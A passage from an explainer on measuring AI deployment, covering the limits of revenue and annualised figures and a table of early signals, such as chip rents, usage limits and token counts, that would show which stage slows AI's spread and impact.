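Revenue also doesn't reflect some other kinds of use. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips doesn't pay the developer. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whether they use the product heavily or not at all. Annualised figures are also uncertain because they project a recent month or quarter over a whole year. Landymore explains that OpenAI adds money from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its other products. A short burst of use can therefore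 raise the figure.

### Early signs of the slowest stage

Better forecasts would need measurements that distinguish one bottleneck from another. The authors of the Asterisk essay are working together on metrics that could show which of their two futures is coming. For the stages between release and wide use, some useful signs already exist:

| Slowest stage | What would show it early |
|---|---|
| Release | Developers use new models internally for longer before selling them, or give customers a shrinking share of their chips |
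| Serving capacity | Short-term chip rents rise, on-demand chips sell out and providers tighten usage limits |
| Cost | Use jumps after a price cut, although the model is no better |
| Adoption | Chips are idle and prices fall, while companies leave AI unused for tasks it does well in tests |
| Effects in the world | Companies use AI heavily, but profits, drug approvals or finished projects don't increase |

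Falling chip rents alone don't show that supply is catching up with demand, because rents can fall when new data centres open or when customers lose interest. Supply is probably catching up if the number of tokens processed keeps growing quickly while rents fall, but weak demand is more likely if token growth slows too. Token counts can also mislead, because they include the history that agents reread. Counting completed AI tasks whose results people use would avoid this problem, but few companies publish such figures.
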